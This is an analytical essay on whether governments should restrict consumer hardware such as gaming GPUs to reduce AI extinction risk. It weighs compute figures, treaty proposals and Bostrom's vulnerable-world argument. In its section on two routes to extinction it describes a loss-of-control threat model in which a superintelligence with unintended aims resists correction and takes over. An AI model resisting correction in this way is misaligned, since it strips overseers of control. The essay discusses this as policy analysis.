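# Whether restricting consumer hardware is justified by the risk of human extinction from AI

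## Consumer hardware and the AI risk it might carry

Consumer hardware is computing equipment sold to the public, such as computers, phones, games consoles and graphics cards. Some people who believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction think governments should heavily restrict this equipment if a modest amount of it, such as a few graphics cards, would be enough to produce an AI able to end humanity. In that case, they argue, preventing extinction would justify the losses to gamers, film editors and small firms. Others argue that restrictions would fail under the same condition, because households and offices already own hundreds of millions of capable machines, and nobody could collect them all before someone used a few to build such an AI.

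Both arguments depend on the minimum hardware, meaning the least anyone could use to train or run a given dangerous AI with the best methods of the day. As researchers find better methods, algorithmic efficiency (the capability a given amount of computation produces) rises and the minimum hardware falls.

### Chips, models and units

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw the pictures in video games, which requires doing much the same calculation for many pixels simultaneously. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, also need many simple calculations done at once. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, explains to programmers that nearly all of a neural network's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers and adding up the results. Nvidia therefore equips both its gaming cards and its data-centre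 products with Tensor Cores, special circuits that multiply small grids in a single instruction.

An AI chip is a processor designed and sold for AI work in data centres, which are buildings that house thousands of computers. Nvidia's H100 was the standard AI chip in 2024. Newer chips have since overtaken it, but analysts still measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100.

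A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the raw speed of an H100 as about 10^15 FLOP/s. Real jobs run slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Dean assumes that training runs at 40% of raw speed. At that rate, one H100 performs roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

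Training produces an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model gives good answers on a huge body of examples. Inference means running the finished model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and anyone with enough hardware can then run these open-weight models privately. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay of July 2026, puts the cost of training the most recent open-weight models at over $100 million. Such models are trained in data centres, even if people later run them on their own computers.

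### A gaming card against an H100

The GeForce RTX 5090 is the most powerful gaming card Nvidia has described. Nvidia lists its specifications in the architecture paper for the series, and those of the H100 on a product page. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, though PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* expected other manufacturers' versions to cost around $2,500. An H100 costs $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten.

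| | RTX 5090 | H100 (SXM version) | H100 ÷ RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 419 | 1,979 | 4.7 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 |
| Speed of reading memory | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 1.9 |
| Fastest link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 7 |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W | 1.2 |
| Price | $1,999 | $40,000 | 20 |

Both speeds in the table assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised figure. Without it, the RTX 5090 reaches 209.5 trillion FLOP/s and the H100 about 990 trillion. Comparing the H100's speed with sparsity to the card's speed without it makes the gap look twice as wide as it is. Comparing speeds at different levels of numerical precision can make the gap look too small. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, close to the H100's best figure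 of 3,958 trillion, but the card's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for the more precise 8-bit.

On paper, 4.7 gaming cards match the computing performance of one H100. Five of them cost about $10,000 at the launch price, a quarter of the price of an H100, and together they have twice its memory. Even so, people still buy H100s.

Consumer cards run into trouble when a model is too big for one card. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so an RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, holds at most 16 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for an H100. Training needs several times more memory, because the machine must also store corrections for every parameter. Someone with five cards has to split the model across them, and the cards then have to exchange intermediate results at every step. H100s do this over NVLink, a dedicated 900 GB/s connection. The RTX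 5090 has no NVLink, so its traffic goes through the computer's ordinary expansion slots at 128 GB/s, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle until the data arrives. Five cards can also draw 2,875 watts, more than an ordinary American wall socket supplies.

Data moves between cards even more slowly when they are spread over several houses. A one-gigabit home internet line carries 0.125 GB/s, about one seven-thousandth of NVLink's capacity, although engineers have found ways for pooled machines to exchange data less often.

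The penalty is much smaller for inference. A model running for a single user has to read its weights from memory to produce each word, and memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. Dean also switches from arithmetic speed to memory speed when estimating how fast AIs will run. By that measure, an RTX 5090 is equivalent to about half an H100, provided the model fits on the card. Consumer hardware can therefore match anywhere from a small fraction of an AI chip to about half of one, depending on the job.

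This makes it hard to draw a legal line between gaming cards and AI chips on performance alone. Dean counts a chip as relevant to AI if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,000 points in total and at least 4 points per square millimetre of chip. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 15,800. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700 in its fastest 8-bit mode, or nearly 9 per square millimetre, so it passes both tests. It stays out of the AI-chip category because of the market Nvidia sells it to. However, the gap between gaming cards and data-centre chips widens with each generation of data-centre product. Dean puts the H100's successor, the B200, at 2.5 times the H100's speed, so matching it would take about twelve gaming cards.

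### Where the world's computing power sits

Analysts have counted AI chips fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world stock is more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figure to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of electricity. Matching their rated performance would take about 70 million RTX 5090s. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace has held, the stock is between 35 and 40 million H100-equivalents in October 2026.

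This count excludes gaming cards because Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives Nvidia's share from its sales of AI GPUs and servers. Nobody seems to have published a worldwide figure for consumer devices in the same units. The closest estimate covers only the United States. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI circuitry, and that using local devices would add 30 to 40% to the country's usable capacity for inference. Consumer devices would then supply about a quarter of the combined total.

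That estimate is probably too high for today, and it wasn't an estimate for training. Dunnmon and colleagues want the United States to use these machines, which may have led them to count generously. Data centres have also kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. After another year at that rate, a similar collection of laptops would add only 10 to 15%.

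The economist DeLong (2026) claims in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* that most of the world's computing power is in pockets and on desks. This counts processors of every sort, and DeLong grants that batteries, idleness and locked-down software keep most of that power out of use. Astral Codex Ten reports a rough estimate from Plan A, a policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. All of them together could therefore train ten to twenty such models, if anyone could organise it. At present growth rates, consumer computing power would only double by the mid-2030s.

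Consumers' share of the hardware is therefore small and shrinking. This is somewhat reassuring if a dangerous AI needs as much hardware as today's leading models do. But if a few cards are enough, the share doesn't matter, because the public already owns many times that number.

### What a dangerous AI would need hardware for

AI companies use their computing power for research, training and inference, the categories in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A restriction on gaming cards would affect each use differently.

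Training demands the most from a single system, for the same reasons that five gaming cards are worse than one H100. But training has to succeed only once, and anyone who obtains the weights can then copy them like any other file. Running a copy takes far less computing power. In Dean's forecast, a leading company in late 2027 runs about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, on 6% of its chips. Given the number of chips Dean expects the company to have, that is roughly one H100-equivalent per copy. This figure comes from a speculative scenario and assumes specialised chips, so it deserves little weight as a prediction, but it does show how a hobbyist could easily run a model that they could not train.

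Research is the easiest of these uses to overlook. Before a company commits to a large training run, its staff test ideas on many smaller models. Dean expects such experiments to take 35% of a leading company's computing power by the end of 2027, compared with about 20% for the large training runs. Some experiments fit on one gaming card, and a method that halves the cost of training halves it for everyone who learns of it. The most extreme worry is that a new design could reach superintelligence on a tiny fraction of current hardware. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers a reader who raised this by saying that such leaps have been rare. That is a fair point about the past, but it rests on a short history.

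### Two routes to extinction

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the loss-of-control route to extinction, somebody builds one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, it resists correction, and humans can no longer stop it from pursuing those aims at their expense. One branch of *AI 2027* ends in such a takeover. To avoid one, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Loss of control could cause extinction without any human intending it, but it requires a kind of AI that does not yet exist. The hardware that matters most is therefore the hardware used to train such an AI and to run the experiments beforehand.

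On the misuse route, people who intend harm use AI for skills they lack, such as how to make a biological weapon. The AI can be much weaker than a superintelligence. Governments already act on milder versions of this worry. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, a model from the company Anthropic, in 2026 over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back once Anthropic had promised extra safeguards. Such safeguards do not work for open-weight models because users can remove them. For misuse, the hardware that matters is whatever runs the model, which might be a single home computer.

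An attacker who misuses AI faces obstacles unrelated to computing. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the attacker must still buy equipment and reagents, set everything up, and notice problems well enough to describe them to the AI. Even a successful attack might not cause extinction, since a disease that killed nine in ten people would leave some 800 million alive. Misuse needs less hardware than loss of control does, but it is also less likely to end in extinction. An argument for restricting graphics cards is incomplete if it combines the low hardware needs of misuse with the extinction risk of loss of control.

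### Why regulation has aimed at data centres

Proponents of compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware it needs, have mostly left consumer devices alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, recommends that data centres report usage and that a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deny advanced chips to states without certified regulation.

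AI chips are a practical target because they are expensive and come from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia's products make up over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. According to Dean, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of its market, and SK Hynix, which makes the fast memory these chips need, has about 60%. There are also few buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns the chips cites Nvidia's disclosure that four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. An inspector could find most of the world's AI chips by visiting a few factories and a few dozen companies, and data centres that use as much power as a town are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten compares controlling the chips with regulating Xanax, a tranquilliser, and argues that the chips would be easier to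 control because fewer and bigger firms make them.

Graphics cards have none of these advantages for a regulator. Shops sell them to millions of buyers whose names nobody records, and owners resell them on second-hand markets. Some campaigners have nonetheless proposed registration limits of only a few AI chips, which are low enough to raise the question of whether gaming cards would count. Plan A would not regulate today's laptops and phones, and would regulate consumer hardware only if production were on course to roughly double.

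## The case for restriction if little hardware is enough

Several writers have each made part of the case for restricting consumer hardware. In full, it runs as follows:

1. Human extinction is irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake that caused it.
2. Some amount of hardware is enough to build an AI that would cause it.
3. Nobody knows how much.
4. The amount falls as methods improve.
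5. Governments should therefore set limits on hardware low, and keep lowering them, even when the limits reach machines that people own at home.

### The premises and who holds them

People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by surviving its early failures. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if the first failure kills everyone, nobody is left to try again. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Hardly anyone disputes this argument about irreversibility, and it means that regulators cannot find the safe amount of hardware by raising the limit until something goes wrong.

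The second premise is easy to accept if the amount of hardware can be as large as a data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view of Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. On that view, enough hardware to build one is enough to end humanity. The premise is relevant to consumer hardware only if the amount is small, and many people who fear superintelligence have no firm opinion on whether it is.

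In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC of the time could run an AI as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and as fast as a human. The estimate assumed that people already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it more efficient. It covered running the AI, and Byrnes treated training separately.

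Byrnes argues that a hobbyist's AI able to create a pandemic would be dangerous even if large companies, with far more hardware, had far smarter AIs that could protect everyone from it. The companies might not use their AIs for defence, or might try and fail. He compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which capable people and powerful institutions have not managed to ban. The comparison shows that protection could fail, but not how likely that is.

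Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows" what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and that researchers cannot reliably predict when an AI will develop them. Byrnes, despite his 75% estimate, begins his answer with "I don't know".

Because of the fourth premise, Yudkowsky's TIME article proposes that governments cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI and lower the cap over the years to offset more efficient training methods. He also asks governments to "track all GPUs sold", which taken literally includes gaming cards. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) expects that people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware.

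If the limit on unmonitored chips has to keep falling, it could soon cover home computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and they infer that the size of the chip clusters governments must monitor falls just as fast. At that rate, a limit of eight H100s, which are about as fast as 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards, would have to fall to a single RTX 5090 in a little over three years to remain equally strict.

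That calculation assumes that the minimum hardware needed will keep falling, but it could level off. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if the limit of human ingenuity was human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though getting close to that limit might take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes could find no written justification for this. If the minimum levelled off at a few thousand H100s, the ceiling would never fall low enough to affect home computers.

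### The asymmetry of errors

On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a low limit on how many advanced AI chips a person may own, such as eight unmonitored H100s. They write that if this limit is lower than it needs to be, a few people make slower progress on interesting projects, but that erring too high "means everyone dies." They say they take no joy in restricting ownership, but that too little would be lost to justify working out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

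This argument is strong for a limit of eight H100s. Nine of them cost at least $270,000 by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. If there is even a modest chance that a few dozen H100s could produce a superintelligence, that small burden seems worth imposing. The argument is much weaker for a limit that covers hardware millions of people own.

### Where the proponents stop

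Most of the people who supply this argument's premises do not accept its conclusion that consumer hardware should be restricted. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous" if AI methods kept improving. But they doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think such monitoring would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They propose instead to ban research that makes the methods more efficient, so that dangerous AI continues to require more hardware than a home computer has.

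Supporters of a hardware limit worry that research could undermine it in three ways. Steady improvement weakens the limit a little each year, which gives governments time to react. A sudden advance could weaken it by several years' worth at once, with little warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that doesn't rely on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and needs far less hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would fail if this third possibility came true.

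*Article VIII* of the draft treaty on the book's website would restrict research into training methods designed for consumer hardware and methods for training one model across many scattered machines. PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of more efficient algorithms, using methods like those governments use against illegal pornography. It also suggests limiting advances in chip-making. People would keep their present computers, but better ones would arrive more slowly.

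A research ban is more attractive than searching homes. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research it would cover, whereas hundreds of millions own computers. But if research continued in secret, governments would eventually have to choose between monitoring home computers and accepting the risk. They would face the same choice if existing methods were already enough to build a dangerous AI on a few gaming cards, because a ban on new methods would come too late.

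### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes". An actual atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

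Governments might first try to suppress the discovery by shutting down research in nuclear physics. They could not explain why without giving away the secret, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would guess correctly, and a few of those would tell others. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently.

The alternative would be to take away the materials, but civilisation can hardly do without metal. If governments banned glass and seized batteries, broken glass would still lie around for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, and that the authorities would resort to informers, frequent raids on homes and summary execution for owning forbidden materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear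 weapons.

If a few gaming cards could produce a fatal AI, they would be like the glass and batteries in this story. They would be easier to control in one respect, since nobody can make a modern graphics card at home, but the danger might be greater. Destroying civilisation with easy nukes would take hundreds of attackers, because each bomb destroys one city, whereas a single superintelligence might be enough. Similarly, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, but would probably be gone within a few years if the same five could make a germ that killed billions.

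Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, which is well short of extinction.

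The more people own enough hardware, the greater the chance that one of them builds a fatal AI. Suppose a million people own it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of building a fatal AI in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Reducing the number of owners to 10,000 would cut the risk to 1%, but reducing it to 500,000 would only cut the risk to 39%. Bostrom is more pessimistic, suggesting that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands. With AI, owners who mean no harm also add to the risk, since they could lose control of a system they believed was safe.

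### The policing it would require

Bostrom thinks restricting materials works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere. In those cases he turns to "preventive policing", which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most intensive version, the High-tech Panopticon, everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for under 1% of world output.

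Bostrom also argues that governments would have to prepare early, because such a system would take years to build, while the time between a dangerous discovery and its first use might be hours or days. They could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would give any future tyrant a ready-made tool.

Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that despots could use surveillance and world government to prevent rebellion, that people with unpopular opinions could lose the protection of anonymity, and that a bad world government might never fall. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He claims that the vulnerability of the world is one reason for stronger policing, and that the strength of this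 reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### Why the asymmetry cannot set a limit

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison contains no such probability, so it can't show where restrictions should stop. Suppose the proposed limit were one gaming card instead of eight H100s. Setting it too low would deprive millions of people of their hobby or part of their work, but setting it too high would still mean that everyone dies. The same reasoning applies to banning laptops or phones, because losing every computer in the world would be a catastrophe but still better than extinction. If the comparison alone were enough to justify a limit of eight H100s, it would also justify banning laptops.

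Yudkowsky and Soares don't reach that conclusion because they judge that not much would be lost with a limit of eight H100s. Scher and colleagues weigh the tradeoff more openly. They acknowledge that scrapping the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, because a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that an ideal treaty "doesn't cost very much".

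People who share this fear also choose very different limits. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and PauseAI would require proof of safety above 10^25. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives 10^27 as an example limit, a thousand times higher than the first. They all believe that extinction would be incomparably worse than slower progress, so the difference must come from their judgements about how much computation is dangerous and what governments could enforce.

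A better version of the argument includes those judgements. The expected number of lives that a ban on gaming cards would save is

p × s × e × 8 billion,

where p is the probability that AI causes extinction if governments do nothing, s is the share of that risk that comes from consumer hardware, and e is the fraction of that share that the ban would remove.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of human extinction from AI is 10%, that consumer hardware accounts for 1% of that risk, and that a ban would remove 10% of the consumer share. The ban would then save 800,000 lives on average. If it cost the world $1 trillion, that would be $1.25 million per life. Small probabilities can therefore support an expensive policy, even if extinction is unlikely. But if the ban removed only 0.1% of the consumer share, because most owners kept their cards, the cost would rise to $125 million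 per life.

Proponents have said most about p. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that regulators, for example in the nuclear industry, act on risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about AI in general, so they don't help estimate s. If the danger comes almost entirely from large data centres, restricting gaming cards would achieve very little even if p were 90%.

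The proponents' claims about effectiveness also concern data centres. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, bases its case on the narrow supply chain for AI chips and on inspectors ensuring that factories which also produce phone chips stop making AI chips. This is a reason to expect restrictions on AI chips to be highly effective, but it doesn't support a ban on gaming cards, which would have to reach the cards people already own.

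Some philosophers count the loss from extinction as including everyone who would ever have lived later, as well as the 8 billion people alive now. The possible loss then becomes so large that almost any ban with some chance of working seems justified, even a ban on laptops. However, on that way of counting, a ban can also do enormous harm. Bostrom says that stopping technological development altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Enforcement could be deadly too. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of nuclear war. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that this made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who puts it below 20%.

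### Choosing a limit under uncertainty

Supporters of a low limit can reply that nobody will ever know these quantities precisely, and that governments have to choose some limit anyway. Setting no limit means betting that no quantity of hardware is dangerous. Scher and colleagues recommend a conservative limit for this reason.

They also give a reason not to wait for better evidence. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments must control inference as well as training, which would be much more intrusive. Anyone who wants to keep the police away from home computers therefore has some reason to support early limits on data centres.

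This reply defeats the objection that governments should do nothing until scientists know exactly where the danger begins, and it justifies a wide margin of safety, especially where the margin would burden people little. But a margin has to start from an estimate. An engineer who isn't sure how much weight an old bridge can bear will post a limit well below the best estimate, but won't close the bridge to pedestrians merely because nobody has proved that it can hold them.

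Each reduction in the limit also imposes its own burden. Lowering it from a large data centre to eight H100s would mostly affect companies, universities and a few rich hobbyists. Lowering it further to one gaming card would affect millions of households, and enforcing it would require knowing what hardware they have at home. This second reduction would add safety only if the minimum hardware lies between those two amounts. A rough estimate that put a substantial probability on that range could justify it, but not knowing where the minimum lies does not.

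## The reply that such a world is already lost

Opponents of restriction reply that if a few gaming cards are enough to end humanity, governments have already lost. They argue that a ban would burden millions of households, and somebody would build the dangerous AI anyway.

This reply combines four claims: there are too many capable machines to recall, nobody can unlearn a method once it is public, a single person who ignores the rules is enough, and large companies would build the dangerous AI long before any hobbyist could. Each claim depends on different facts, but people often switch between them mid-argument.

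### Too many machines to recall

Some critics of a moratorium on advanced AI think that only a totalitarian world government could enforce one, by cracking down on every personal computer. Defenders answer that governments already control ordinary goods without totalitarian measures. Many countries limit sales of the decongestant pseudoephedrine because it can be used to make methamphetamine, but they don't search every home for it. The critics point out that some pseudoephedrine still gets through. That is tolerable because a stray packet makes only a little methamphetamine, but it wouldn't be if one could kill most of humanity.

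How well the comparison works depends on how many packets a person needs. Millions of people already have what they need if one gaming card is enough to build a fatal AI, but almost nobody does if it takes 500. That many cards would cost about $1 million and draw nearly 290 kilowatts, several times what the wiring of a house can carry, so a seller or an electricity company might notice. Astral Codex Ten argues similarly that even if the Chinese government could enlist the 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers needed to train one leading model, it could not do so secretly.

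Governments could also leave existing machines alone and control new ones. In a discussion under *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a blog post about hardware limits, the author suggests allowing only people who respect the limits to have lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Governments could use the same control to halt progress in chips, so that home computers stopped getting faster. Another idea is to redesign powerful chips to run only approved programs, as iPhones and games consoles already do. These measures would help if today's home computers are too weak to build a fatal AI but future ones would be powerful enough. A supporter of redesigned chips concedes that they would come too late if a laptop from 2026 could already build one.

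New rules also take time to work. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if powerful AI is coming soon, it is too late for policies on chip production to matter. After discussion with readers, the author conceded that export controls probably would matter. Export controls can work faster because they change who receives the chips that factories are already making. A limit on sales of gaming cards would work much more slowly, because most of the cards would already be in people's homes and it would take effect only as those broke or became too weak to be useful.

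### Methods that nobody can unlearn

Police can seize a computer, but a method for training AI may fit into a few pages of text. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that some leading people at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world. He was gloomy about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.)

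He is right that a published method is hard to withdraw. However, nobody has yet published a way to build a superintelligence at home, so governments could still try to stop the research before anyone does. One supporter of a research ban cites a precedent, claiming that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has heavily curtailed research into cheaper ways to make nuclear weapons.

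Nuclear research is less tightly controlled than this suggests. Since the 1970s, physicists have explored ways of enriching uranium with lasers. If one became cheap and simple, someone might be able to make bomb material in a basement. The authorities would probably investigate anyone who tried to enrich uranium by the kilogram, but scientists are free to invent new lasers and publish the designs. One physics book from the 1980s devoted a chapter to laser enrichment and suggested directions for further work, without mentioning the danger. Nobody has found a cheap method, probably more because the physics is difficult than because of regulation.

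A ban on AI research would work best if progress depends on large companies. Governments could then cut off investment and act against anyone who published a faster training method, while leaving the rest of computer science alone. The ban would be much less effective if a theorist with a notebook could discover a far more efficient kind of AI. People who disagree about the ban usually disagree about which of these is more likely.

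There is some evidence that some improvements in AI methods help more at larger scales. Researchers at MIT compared LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with modern transformers. Switching to transformers was equivalent to having 6.3 times as much computing power in a tiny training run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much in a run 30 times larger. Someone testing such an idea on a home computer could therefore miss how valuable it was. Efficiency gains measured in data centres may also overstate how quickly home computers are catching up. This is a single comparison, though, and other improvements may work equally well at every size.

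A builder may also need more than the method. Somebody with a garage laboratory might be able to breed a dangerous strain of bacteria, but only from an existing strain. Similarly, the human brain learns efficiently partly because it starts with the results of evolution, encoded in our genes. Somebody with a home computer might be able to produce a dangerous AI only by starting from a large model that a company had already trained. In that case, keeping such models private would protect people even after the method was public, without restricting graphics cards.

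### One builder is enough

Even if governments stopped 99 out of 100 attempts to build a fatal AI, the hundredth could kill everyone. This is a good reason to doubt that imperfect enforcement could work forever, but enforcement may still delay the fatal attempt by a long time.

Suppose that without restrictions somebody would build a fatal AI at home on average once every two years. If r is the number of such successes per year and b is the share that governments block, the average wait is

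1 / (r × (1 − b)).

With r at 0.5 and b at 90%, the wait grows from 2 years to 20. But this assumes r stays constant, and r would probably rise as methods improved and more people had enough hardware. If r tripled every year, blocking 90% of attempts would delay the disaster by only about two years.

The number of attempts also depends on people's motives. Very few people want to start a pandemic, but many might build a superintelligence because they believed it would be safe and wonderful. Some opponents of superintelligence hope to discourage such attempts through social pressure, with universities cutting funding and colleagues shunning anyone who works on it. That could slow research considerably, since few people can work on a hard problem for years without discussing it. It would do less to stop a confident hobbyist from following published instructions.

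Yudkowsky thinks a delay is worth having even if the technology spreads and other people end the world a year later. Other supporters compare a delay to remission in a patient with a terminal illness. Researchers might also use the time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which would prevent the disaster. Yudkowsky warns, crediting Andrew Critch, that pessimism can be self-fulfilling because people who believe cooperation is impossible won't attempt it.

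Delay can also backfire if careful developers stop and reckless ones continue, because the world may lose the defences that the careful ones would have built. Some critics therefore consider a half-successful moratorium worse than none. This is a more serious objection to closing data centres than to restricting gaming cards, because the careful developers don't depend on gaming cards.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives some idea of how long restrictions on hardware could delay AI development. With one forecaster's settings, an AI able to take over the coding at an AI company arrives in 2030. That date moves to 2039 if the computing power used for research and training stops growing at the start of 2027, but only to March 2031 if it stops growing two years later. Acting early therefore makes a large difference in this model, although the dates depend on many uncertain assumptions.

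Restricting gaming cards would delay the discovery of a dangerous method far less. Under the same model's assumptions, ten times as much computing power for experiments increases research effort only 2.5-fold. Even if gaming cards supplied a tenth of the computing power for experiments, removing all of them would reduce research effort by only about 4%. To work, a ban would therefore have to stop people from using the method after its discovery.

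### Large projects arrive first

Many people who oppose restricting gaming cards argue that it would make little difference, because companies will always be far ahead of hobbyists. A company with hundreds of thousands of AI chips can use any method that works on a home computer, and will usually get much better results. By the time a home computer could train something like today's leading models, the companies' models would be much more capable. Humanity might already be extinct if those models were uncontrollable, and if they were safe, they could protect people from whatever a hobbyist built.

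This is a good argument as long as governments let companies keep making their AIs more powerful. If a treaty limited how powerful those AIs could become, methods might keep improving until a home computer could reach the same limit. Plan A would raise its limit gradually, which would leave the companies some lead, but a strict, permanent ban would leave them none. Home hardware therefore becomes a serious concern only after governments have restricted data centres, so it makes little sense to restrict gaming cards first.

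The companies' lead also matters less for misuse, because an attacker doesn't need the best AI in the world. A better AI makes the attack less likely to succeed only if its owners use it for defence.

Anyone who relies on the companies' lead over hobbyists should not also claim that home computers have already doomed the world. If companies reach every dangerous capability years before hobbyists do, governments still have years to act, and they should direct that action at the companies.

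### Whether defence could replace restriction

Some people hope that powerful AI will make hardware restrictions unnecessary. Friendly AIs could fix software flaws before attackers found them, and design vaccines within days of an outbreak. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that there might be less need to pause AI development if AI decisively favoured defenders in the most important areas. It adds that this is difficult because defenders must protect many weak points, while "offense needs only one success."

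Byrnes doubts that companies with better AIs would reliably protect everyone else. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* is also sceptical of what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mainly a matter of developing defensive technologies faster. It expects this approach to do some good, but doubts that many supposedly defensive technologies would make catastrophic conflicts rarer if they spread widely.

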